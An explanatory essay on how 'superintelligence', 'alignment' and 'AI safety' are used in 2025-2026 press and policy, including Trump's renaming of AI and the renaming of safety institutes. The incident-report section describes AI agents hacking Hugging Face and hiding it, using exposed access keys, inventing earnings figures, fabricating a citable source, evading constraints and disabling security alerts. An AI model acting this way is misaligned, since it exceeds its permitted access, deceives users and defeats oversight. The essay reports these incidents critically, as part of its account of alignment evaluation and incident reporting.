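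In September, Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence". If he meant AI in general, he was stating an industrial policy that many governments share. Casar, in a statement reported by Common Dreams, responded as though Trump meant AI smarter than humans. He said experts were warning that superintelligence "could kill countless numbers of people", and complained that Trump wanted to encourage it. This was a little unfair, because Trump had introduced his new meaning in the same speech, though the word he chose already had a meaning. When Sanders spoke to the Associated Press about "a super intelligence", he added that he meant one that becomes "smarter than human beings" and could act outside human control. Bostrom's definition already included being smarter than humans.

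### Who took up the word, and who refused

Outside government, the term's main supporters have been executives. Elon Musk corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), and SpaceXAI became SpaceXSI. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, also backed the change, according to 72news.ru. Both may like the name, but they also have reason to stay on good terms with the president.

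On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". On 28 November, the day the 60 days ran out, he criticised the Fox News host Shannon Bream for repeatedly saying "artificial". He also announced that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would "soon be making that term mandatory". He added, "Like me, he likes ACCURACY in language!", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*.

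The SEC regulates public companies, so it can't control what television presenters say. It might question companies that use the old term in their filings. To impose a binding rule, it would probably have to weigh the costs against the benefits, and companies could sue, arguing that the rule compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the SEC couldn't force companies to use particular wording, and William Birdthistle, a former director of its investment management division, doubted that the agency could enforce the term even using all its powers. *The Atlantic*, as summarised by 72news.ru, thought the term was more likely to become a test of loyalty. A rule might also defeat Trump's purpose. Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks to humanity, and the warning would sound worse if the company had to write "advanced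 super intelligence".

Most of the public critics objected to forcing people to use the term. Billy Binion, a reporter for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, compared the mandate to progressives' insistence on the phrase "birthing person". Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, said he would "immediately disregard" anything from a person who endorsed the term. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*, which collected these reactions, also noted that Trump had not explained who would have to use the word. Specialist publications were more concerned with meaning. In *'Super Intelligence'*, Croxton (2026) wrote on the military news site Defense One that the president was renaming AI with a term that already had a technical meaning. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) made the same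 complaint in its headline.

### A borrowed word or a new one

The evidence that Trump took the word "superintelligence" from the AI-risk community is weak. His reasons for the change all concern the word "artificial", which he dislikes because it sounds fake. The alternatives in his poll were "Extreme" and "Supreme", neither of which conveys Bostrom's idea. Trump seems to have wanted a grander adjective, and "super" won. Common Dreams, an outlet hostile to him, inferred from his United Nations speech that he didn't know the term had a specific meaning, and nothing in the order contradicts this.

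On the other hand, the word "superintelligence" was hard to avoid by September 2026. Meta had named a division after it, Sanders had announced a bill to ban the technology, and Coxon had accused his former employers of racing towards it. Trump may have picked up the word, without its definition, from any of them or from the executives he was meeting. The sequence of events doesn't show whether he borrowed the word or came up with it independently. A draft of the order or an aide's testimony might settle the question, but neither has become public.

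The timing suggests that the AI-risk community contributed indirectly to the change. According to Hindustan Times, Trump first floated the new name to allay fears that AI industry leaders had raised about unrestrained development, and the community had done much to spread those fears. If that account is right, the community's warnings about superintelligence helped bring about a policy that makes those warnings harder to express.

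## Alignment in press and policy usage

The accord that six companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026 commits them to monitor the "alignment" of their models but doesn't define the word. Researchers had used it for more than a decade, with meanings ranging from doing what one customer asks to doing what is good for humanity. By the time it reached the White House, journalists, politicians and people who run chatbots on their own computers had added several more meanings.

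### From friendly AI to intent alignment

Yudkowsky first called the goal "friendly AI". In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he used the term for a machine that would stay benevolent towards humanity even after rewriting its own program many times. In a 2004 essay he suggested that such a machine should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". This is the most ambitious of the technical senses, because the machine would have to work out what humanity would want after much more thought.

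In November 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, wrote on the website Edge that the field should aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He likes to cite King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Any goal people write down will leave something out, so a capable machine that pursues it single-mindedly may destroy what they forgot to mention. Russell used "values" to mean people's preferences about how the future goes, and he did not want to install one moral code in every machine.

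In 2016 Russell and three colleagues defined "value alignment" mathematically. In their model, a person and a robot both earn points for satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows what these are. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that its owner wants coffee and a 40% chance that she wants tea. The right drink earns 10 points, the wrong one earns nothing, and asking loses 1 point because it's a nuisance. The robot asks, because its expected score is 9 if it asks and 6 if it guesses coffee. Once it is 95% sure, guessing has an expected score of 9.5, so it stops asking. The scheme is attractive because uncertainty makes the robot defer to its owner, but a robot that is confident and wrong has no reason to ask.

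Paul Christiano's definition is narrower. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) he called an AI aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Such a system may still misunderstand the operator, as a conscientious human assistant may. Christiano left out what the operator ought to want. He also treated alignment as only one way of controlling AI, so locking a hostile system inside a secure computer might keep people safe but wouldn't align it. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, he called the property "intent alignment" and described the stereotypical failure as a system that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

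A system can be aligned in Christiano's sense and still do harm. Suppose a firm buys old debts that no court would still enforce, and tells an AI system to collect as much as it can. The system picks out debtors who are elderly or easily frightened, calls them late in the evening, and never mentions that they are free to refuse. It is aligned in Christiano's sense because it is trying to do what the firm wants. Matuschak (2023) warned in the online note *AI alignment* that aligned AI "still poses terrible risk" and asked, "aligned with what?!" Christiano would not disagree, since he has described intent alignment as perhaps the minimum anyone would want. Russell's approach could also take the debtors' preferences into account, though somebody would have to decide how to weigh them against the firm's.

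### What reporters and officials mean

Many news reports in 2026 used "alignment" to mean obedience. On 16 September OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a policy for telling the public when its models misbehave. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* said misalignment occurs when a model "takes actions that humans didn't intend". Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reported that OpenAI defined it as behaviour at odds with a model's "intended goals, instructions or safety constraints".

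Other outlets gave "alignment" a moral meaning. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* covered the same policy but defined alignment as making sure that an AI system "does what is best for humans". After the White House meeting, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described the accord as a pledge to monitor whether systems "follow human intentions and values". The debt collector is aligned by ITPro's definition but not by the Indian Express's. NPR's wording combines both ideas, though in that example the firm's intentions plainly conflict with most people's values.

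People who download models often use "alignment" to mean refusing requests. In May 2023 the programmer Eric Hartford published instructions for making "uncensored" models. He wrote that most popular models had "some sort of embedded alignment", which kept them from explaining how to make drugs or bombs. His method was to delete the refusals from the training examples. In this sense a model can be too aligned. That complaint makes more sense if "alignment" means doing what the developer wants rather than what the user wants, because the developer wanted the refusals.

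Refusals soon became a political subject. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen compared AI alignment to social media moderation and told readers not to let "the thought police" suppress AI. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which cited a model that had changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its pictures. The order required agencies to buy only language models that were "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Philip Seargeant, a linguist at the Open University, told TechCrunch that language is never neutral and that pure objectivity is a fantasy. He is probably right about objectivity, but a government can reasonably ask for a model that depicts historical figures accurately. The order partly addressed the difficulty by letting suppliers disclose the instructions and tests behind a model's ideological judgements.

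The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, which came out on the same day, used the word "alignment" for a fault, telling officials to test Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The Chinese government does require something close to this. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, say that services must "uphold the Core Socialist Values". Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and their models must refuse at least 95% of a separate bank of questions that the company has marked for refusal. Officials can test this kind of alignment fairly easily because the state has said what it wants and set a pass mark.

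Officials also use alignment in its ordinary sense of agreement between parties. The American plan's section "Align Protection Measures Globally" is about persuading allies to adopt similar export controls, not about how a model behaves. British readers may find the word especially confusing because their government promised the European Union "full alignment" with some of its market rules in December 2017, and the country then argued for years over what that meant. A reader could take news that Britain and Canada are supporting an alignment project to be about a trade deal.

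### Official texts, and whether anyone could test them

The Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, refers to "alignment with human intent" without specifying whose intent, so a company's intent, such as a debt collector's, would qualify. It provides no test for this alignment, although it includes a general call for developers to test their systems for safety. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a researcher wrote that key aspects of AI alignment "remain under-defined".

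Readers interpreted the phrase differently. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, one contributor graded the wording "maybe B+" and noted that it did not mention an AI takeover. A news summary, *What is the Bletchley Declaration from UK's Global AI Safety Summit* (Das, 2023), reported that leaders had resolved to regulate AI so that it aligned with human intent, but the declaration contains no such promise. It names alignment as a source of risk, and on regulation it says only that countries should consider an approach that is "pro-innovation and proportionate".

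In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, the successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce, launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund. Its partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. The fund uses "alignment" to mean making AI systems behave as people intend, and it invites proposals from fields including economics and computational complexity theory. It doesn't require companies to show that their models are aligned. Part of its purpose is to pay for developing tests of alignment, which is some evidence that British officials knew the phrase in their own declaration wasn't yet measurable.

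The EU's Code of Practice, the most careful of these texts, lists "misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values" separately among the model features that companies should consider when they look for systemic risks. Its example of the second is disregard for fundamental rights. Companies that sign must evaluate their models, decide beforehand which risks are acceptable and report to the Commission's AI Office, which can check whether they have done so. But the code does not set an acceptable level for either kind of misalignment.

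The White House accord is shorter. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its text, in which the clause on monitoring alignment also bars models from hacking into other systems "in unintended ways". An investigator could check afterward whether a model had hacked into a system, although lawyers might argue over "unintended". On alignment, the companies promise only to monitor their models, and each company decides for itself whether what it sees is an issue to fix. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method.

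Even a willing auditor would struggle to verify a model's alignment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet. The company instead gives models fixed tests, observes them at work, and uses other AI systems to try to provoke them into misbehaving. One fixed test checks whether a model attacks computers outside its assigned task, and another checks whether it hides obstacles from the user.

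OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This was somewhat surprising, because models increasingly notice when they are being tested, which might lead them to behave better in tests than elsewhere. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores helped rank models but didn't accurately predict how often each would misbehave.

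Outside evaluators are no more confident. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about what happens outside the test. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology found that validated methods and common terminology for monitoring AI systems in use were still "nascent". The accord's auditors therefore have to choose both a meaning for "alignment" and a way to measure it.

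### Does the ambiguity serve anyone?

Some critics think this vagueness is useful to the companies. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) note that most words are polysemous, meaning they have several related senses. This is usually harmless, but it becomes strategic when a speaker can foreseeably gain by giving one audience a grand impression while keeping a modest definition in reserve. The speaker need not intend to deceive anyone, since investors, journalists and funders will reward the impressive reading anyway. The paper calls this practice "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslighting".

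LaCroix and colleagues argue that the public hears "alignment" as a promise of moral harmony between machines and people, while developers measure something much narrower, such as how well a model's answers score with a second model trained to predict what human raters prefer. If the product then hurts someone, the developer can say that it only ever claimed the narrower thing. They make the same argument about "hallucination", "reasoning" and "agent". They suggest that researchers who talk to outsiders should describe how closely a model's outputs match the preferences of its developers or users. They would also accept "software bug" or "design defect" for a misaligned system.

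One well-known case partly fits this pattern. In January 2022 OpenAI announced a method of training models on human ratings under the title *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. In the technical paper, the researchers wrote that the method aligned the model with a particular group, mostly the raters OpenAI had hired and its own researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". LaCroix and colleagues argue that such caveats don't excuse the word, because researchers can foresee that outsiders will take it in its everyday sense. That is a fair complaint about the title. But the researchers stated the limit before anybody had challenged them, which suggests they weren't keeping a narrow definition in reserve.

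The history of the word also counts against the charge. The paper describes a pattern in which a field borrows an everyday word and gives it a narrow technical meaning. But in everyday English, "alignment" describes things like the position of car wheels, and its moral sense came from researchers. Russell used it to refer to human values, and Christiano then narrowed it in a public post written to announce the change. LaCroix and colleagues accept that sciences normally make loose words more exact, and object only when this is done irresponsibly. Christiano's narrowing seems responsible, since he announced it publicly.

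Companies have also used the word in public to admit failure. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, said in September 2026 that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed". Two months later, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it could not yet "fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and so kept models in training away from the live internet. LaCroix and colleagues argue that talk of dangerous AI advertises its power as effectively as talk of wonderful AI. No doubt it sometimes does, but if good news and bad news both count as hype, nothing a company says could be evidence against their theory. OpenAI also held back a finished model, which costs money.

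Their proposed substitute, "bug", also loses some of the meaning. In July 2026, a month after the paper's conference, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face during a test and tried to hide what they had done. Hugging Face hosts AI models and is listed in the paper as Luccioni's affiliation. A programmer can usually trace a bug to a faulty instruction, but nobody wrote an instruction to attack Hugging Face. "Bug" also suggests a program that has stopped working properly, while the agents were very good at what they were doing.

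The argument applies better to the accord, in which the companies promised to monitor alignment without defining it. They will meet to write the standards themselves. If they define alignment as obedience to the developer, they will have kept their promise, although NPR's listeners will have understood it to mean that somebody was checking the models against human values. This would suit the companies even if nobody planned it.

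### "Misaligned" in incident reports and testimony

After the Hugging Face attack, "misalignment" also became a category for reporting incidents. Under OpenAI's policy, any employee can flag a case, and safety staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News reported that the company aims to disclose simple cases within six business days and those that need a little investigation within twelve. Complex cases have no deadline. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), the Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case, so the most serious incidents may take longest to reach the public. The company may first have to warn the victims, but outsiders can't tell whether a delay is for that reason or for the company's own convenience.

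The six cases that OpenAI published with the policy vary widely. ITPro described an unreleased model that rewrote the summaries it used to continue its work, so as to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of this. Another model, asked for earnings figures, used access keys it had found exposed online, failed to get the figures, and made them up. A third worked out an answer about the sizes of lakes and, when the user asked for a source, uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it. OpenAI warned that these were single instances and did not show how often its models misbehave.

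OpenAI's category of misalignment is wider than Christiano's. The company has also disclosed that an agent turned off security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, an office chat program, and it interpreted that instruction as covering the alerts. If the agent misread the instruction, it was trying to do what the user wanted. Under Christiano's definition, the agent would be aligned but mistaken, while OpenAI reports the incident as misalignment. The table compares this agent with three other cases.

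| Case | Tries to do what its operator wants | Aligned by OpenAI's reporting definition | Does what is best for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The debt collector | Yes | Yes, unless its developer's rules forbid such calls | No |
| The agent that turned off security alerts | Yes, if it misread the instruction honestly | No | No |
| The model that invented earnings figures | No | No | No |
| A Chinese chatbot that refuses political questions, as the law requires | Yes | Yes | People disagree |

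A wide definition is sensible for an incident log. Airlines collect reports of near misses as well as crashes, because small failures may have the same causes as large ones. But the word becomes confusing outside the log. On 5 October 2026 Alex Turner, a former alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, warned the New York City Council of a race to build "our own adversary here at home, which is misaligned AI". Dugan quoted the remark in the *Wall Street Journal* without explaining the term. Turner meant something like Christiano's stereotype, a capable system working against humanity. A council member who had read about the lake sizes three weeks earlier might reasonably have been confused to hear the same word used for both.

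The small cases don't refute Turner, because he was warning about what companies are racing to build, and they don't confirm that the adversary already exists. Mallen told NPR there was now "pretty strong evidence" that current systems which cheat on a task aren't doing so for the sake of some very long-term goal, and he called this really good news.

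## AI safety: the rise of the phrase and the government retreat from it

AI safety, which includes alignment research, is the broadest of the community's terms and the one governments adopted most eagerly. In 2023 and 2024 officials put the word "safety" in the names of a summit, several new institutes and an international network. From February 2025 the British and American governments began to remove it, though much of the work continued under other names.

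### Two meanings

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is often credited with the term "AI safety". In a 2011 conference paper, he called for "artificial intelligence safety engineering" and argued that trying to teach machines ethics was a mistake. Many more researchers came across the phrase in 2016, when Dario Amodei, then at Google, and five colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of its examples was a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess, and so might switch off its own vision. The example is relevant to both household accidents and superintelligence, so people worried about either could use the phrase without agreeing on its purpose.

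By 2023, people in the AI-risk community usually used "AI safety" to mean preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI. Other people used it to mean preventing any harm from any AI, including a car that fails to recognise a pedestrian or a program that rejects job applicants because of their race.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argued for the wide meaning in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They thought tying the phrase to existential risk could put off researchers who work on safety for other reasons and mislead the public about what the field does. It might also turn people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe against safety measures in general. To show how broad the field was, they searched two indexes of scholarly papers in November 2023, followed the citations of 11 influential works, and kept 383 of 2,783 papers. The largest group dealt with "noise and outliers", meaning models that fail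 on messy or unusual data. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included work on whether a machine would let people correct it, a question the AI-risk community has long studied.

The review is better evidence of what academics study than of what they call it. The search looked for papers on AI containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", so a paper on robust classification could be included without using the phrase "AI safety", though the researchers required each paper to show a concern with making AI safe. They also acknowledged leaving out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people use the narrow meaning every day.

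OpenAI used the word "safety" far more often after 2022. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles that the company put on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. "Safe", "safety" and "safely" appeared 64 times in 2022, 384 times in 2023 and 687 times in 2024. "Alignment" peaked at 57 uses in 2022, and "ethics" and related words never appeared more than seven times in a year.

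Wilfley and her colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and alignment, and they accuse it of ethics-washing, or using moral language to protect its reputation. Their figures support a weaker claim, because OpenAI hardly ever wrote about ethics and "safety" had little to replace. The study also counts mentions without adjusting for the amount of text, so part of the rise may come from OpenAI publishing more. The counts don't separate the two meanings of "safety" either, since the 2024 total includes a post about protecting children as well as articles about catastrophic risk.

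### The institutes

The US and British governments both used "AI safety" in its wide sense when they founded safety institutes in November 2023. Kamala Harris announced the US institute in a London speech, where she also asked whether losing health insurance was not existential for one old man. A day later, when Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the government said the institute would look at everything from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme risk of people losing control of AI completely.

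According to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), Britain's AI Safety Institute was the first state-backed body of its kind and the model for those in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which in 2024 launched a consortium of about 200 partners from industry and elsewhere to help with the institute's work.

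Official use of the phrase peaked on 21 November 2024, when institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Union launched a joint body in San Francisco. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. But Trump had won re-election sixteen days earlier, and the Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order on AI, which it accused of imposing "radical left-wing ideas" (The National, 2026).

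### Paris

By then the word "safety" had already gone from the summits' titles. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in 2023, but its successor in May 2024 was the AI Seoul Summit. France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit a year later. The French had settled on their title before Trump returned to office, so his government can't have been the reason. Host governments wanted to talk about investment, jobs and public services, and calling the meeting a safety summit would have suggested it was about what can go wrong.

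The American vice-president, JD Vance, was much blunter. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he told the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, adding that he had come to talk about AI opportunity. He said nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute* quotes his demand for international rules that foster the technology rather than strangle it.

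Vance's reasons bear on both meanings of the phrase. When a big company asks for safety regulation, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Jack Stilgoe and other critics on the opposite political side had said something similar about Bletchley. Vance also distinguished between protecting a child from a predator on the internet, which he supported, and preventing an adult from reading an opinion that a government calls misinformation. He said he was not rejecting every safety concern, but he treated much of the subject as cover for monopoly or censorship.

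The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. Britain also declined, complaining that the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*. No staff from the American safety institute went to Paris with Vance, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced that month that she was leaving.

### Kyle's reasons

On 14 February, three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Engineers usually use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against deliberate attacks.

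In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications", and listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would get a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and it would lead the testing of models "wherever they come from, open or closed". It would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said his department was handling bias through its work on AI assurance (checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly) and a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

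Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on the same day, described the new name as a better fit for the priorities that the institute's staff "have always focussed on". Computing also reported him as saying that the work "won't change". He may have been right about how the staff spent their time, since weapons and cyberattacks were prominent from the beginning. But the 2023 launch announcement had included bias and misinformation in the institute's scope, so Kyle did narrow what the institute had publicly promised to cover.

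Fortune (2025) summarised the change as an end to the institute's focus on bias and on disinformation spread by AI. Kyle did not use the word "disinformation" in either text, and used the phrase "freedom of speech" instead. That phrase makes the institute sound like a censor rather than a body doing useful research into how chatbots spread false claims. Vance had described misinformation policy in much the same way earlier in the week. Kyle had a domestic reason for the change, since the public expected such a body to concentrate on keeping the country safe. He may also have wanted to please Washington, but he did not give that as a reason in either text.

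At the end, both documents still include the fear that gave the AI-risk community its name. Citing the International AI Safety Report, Kyle warned that the danger might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain must not ignore this. Danger from the models is strictly a safety problem, because no attacker is involved, but he put it under security.

Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed signs that the government's institute might investigate the risks of using leading models in defence, where hackers could exploit the models' weaknesses or extract sensitive training data. But she feared that officials would carry out piecemeal or superficial checks "under the banner of security" and then declare the systems fit for use. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

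Kyle did not answer her by name. In his written statement he took the opposite view of partnerships, calling them a strength that lets the government run scientific tests of new capabilities. On the day of the renaming he had also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its chatbot, Claude, in public services. Both have a point. The institute can't test an unreleased model unless the company provides it, but a government that hopes to use that company's product in its own departments has a reason to avoid bad news about it. Changing "safety" to "security" did nothing about that conflict, which had existed under the old name too.

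### Washington takes longer

The American institute kept its name for the first four months of Trump's term. In February 2025, after news of planned job cuts at NIST, Axios (2025) asked former officials and campaigners what the loss would mean. Brad Carson, president of the lobby group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that losing so many technical staff would "gravely undermine" American leadership in AI.

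The phrase "AI safety" disappeared from government paperwork first. In early March, NIST sent the members of its consortium a new version of their research agreement. According to Biometric Update, a trade news site, NIST told scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. B&T, an Australian marketing magazine relaying the original report in *Wired*, described a change to the skills NIST expected of members. In both accounts, the agreement asked them to reduce "ideological bias". The earlier version had encouraged them to find and fix bias related to gender, race, age or wealth, and had mentioned tools for tracking misinformation. Dropping these requests did not amount to a ban on the work, but partners would have understood what the new administration wanted.

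On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science", and uses "safety" only in the institute's old name. Lutnick complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. He then promised that AI would remain secure to national security standards, so he presumably objected to who had been setting the standards.

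Under the US Department of Commerce announcement, CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate capabilities that could threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would study foreign AI systems for hidden back doors and "covert, malicious behavior". It was also to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation, a task closer to trade policy than to testing.

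The list omits loss of control, which Kyle had explicitly kept. The word "demonstrable" also matters, because the AI-risk community has always argued that people should prepare for some dangers before anyone can demonstrate them. The list did not stop CAISI from testing whether an American model deceives its users, but officials named covert behaviour only as a danger from adversaries' systems.

The following month, the White House planned to revise Biden-era federal guidance on AI safety, Michigan Public (2025) reported, alongside Trump's order against "woke" AI. The order described diversity policies and related ideas as "an existential threat to reliable AI", using "existential" about the reliability of AI rather than human survival.

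NIST's consortium kept "safety" in its name until May 2026, when it became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST said the change reflected Trump's AI plan and "newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption. The consortium now has six groups working on measurement and evaluation. NIST said it would continue "some of its previous work" but did not say which parts it would drop.

After Trump's order on "Super Intelligence", CAISI changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name since 2024.

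### The network follows

The international network dropped "safety" from its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the new name reflected the group's "evolving priorities" and the need for testing to keep up with the technology. Ministers and officials spoke of trust, adoption and rigorous evaluation. MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* treated the change as part of a trend.

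All ten members stayed and continued the work the old name described. They completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators at a 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose a test, get a model to perform at its best, and record the results so that others can compare them. This matters because two institutes that test the same model differently may reach opposite conclusions about whether it is dangerous.

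Several of the network's members still have "safety" in their names. The Singapore AI Safety Institute contributed a paper on testing whole systems, and the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute wrote one on what evaluators should publish. France's institute, INESIA, has *sécurité* in its name, which the AI Security Institute translates as "security". The French word can also mean "safety", so France could have moved from one meaning to the other without changing the institute's name.

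### What stopped and what continued

| Body | Name in 2024 | Latest name | Dropped or stopped | Continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | Bias and free speech as areas of focus | Tests for weapons and cyberattack capabilities; research on loss of control; publication |
| American institute | US AI Safety Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | References to bias and misinformation; later, public reports on models | Testing of leading models before release |
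| NIST's consortium | AI Safety Institute Consortium | Artificial Intelligence Consortium | "AI safety" and "AI fairness" in members' agreements | Work on measurement and evaluation |
| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | No particular project announced | Shared testing methods |

Britain's AI Security Institute has become busier since it changed its name. Five months after the change it launched the Alignment Project, and almost anyone would call alignment research safety work. It has also followed Kyle's instruction on open models. It reports that recent open models, which anyone can download, perform about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models did four to seven months earlier. In most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

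The institute hasn't entirely given up the subjects that Kyle seemed to exclude. It ran large experiments on how chatbots change people's minds, a question close to the 2023 worries about AI and misinformation, and published the results in *Science*. Its website still says that governments must help to make advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial".

Government spending follows the same pattern. In October 2026 the government announced an extra £120 million for the institute, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The Budget also gave £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit that will investigate "rogue agentic incidents", according to Professional Security's *Budget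 comments* (2026). This funds work on the AI-risk community's oldest fear, an agent that goes rogue by itself, as a security matter.

CAISI has fared much worse. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs the centre as well. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, an odd request from a company the centre examines.

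The centre is also moving closer to the president. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House because of trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department. CNA says CAISI still helps test leading models before companies release them. But outsiders can no longer see the results, so they can't judge how good the tests are.

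### A label, a narrowing or a loss

Some people saw little more than a change of label. When Lutnick announced CAISI, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* carried a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation that welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The group's president had warned about the job cuts in February. The group may have been relieved, and it may also have hoped that praise would encourage the government to keep that mission.

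Carvao (2025) argued the opposite in an opinion piece for Harvard's Kennedy School. He wrote that the extra letter in CAISI was "no accident" and was a sign of a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. His piece appeared in July 2025, a month after the announcement, so he had hardly any work under the new name to judge. Lutnick's list of tasks gave his argument some support, especially the duty to fight foreign regulation.

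Others think governments narrowed the subject to national security. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, told the Associated Press that the Trump administration was treating model safety as a security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. He thinks this pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The OECD instead describes the British renaming as broadening the mandate by adding security threats to the original safety work. That description is hard to reconcile with Kyle's letter. The OECD also dates the change to January 2025, a month too early.

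In Britain, the evidence fits a narrowing of what "safety" meant. The institute gave up some of the wide meaning, kept nearly all of the narrow one, and then got more money for it. People in the AI-risk community lost the word "safety" but kept most of their agenda, while scholars of bias and discrimination lost their claim on the country's best-funded AI body. The Fairness Innovation Challenge may be good, but it has no comparable institute to support it.

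The American case also started as a narrowing, but by late 2026 it looks more like a loss. The new name is not to blame, since CAISI worked under it for about a year before the departures and silence of 2026, and a body with $10 million and no permanent director would struggle under any name. Some people told the Associated Press that moving closer to Trump might bring the centre more prominence and money. Even if it does, the public may still not learn what the centre finds, and its safety tests would then mainly help the people who already know the results.

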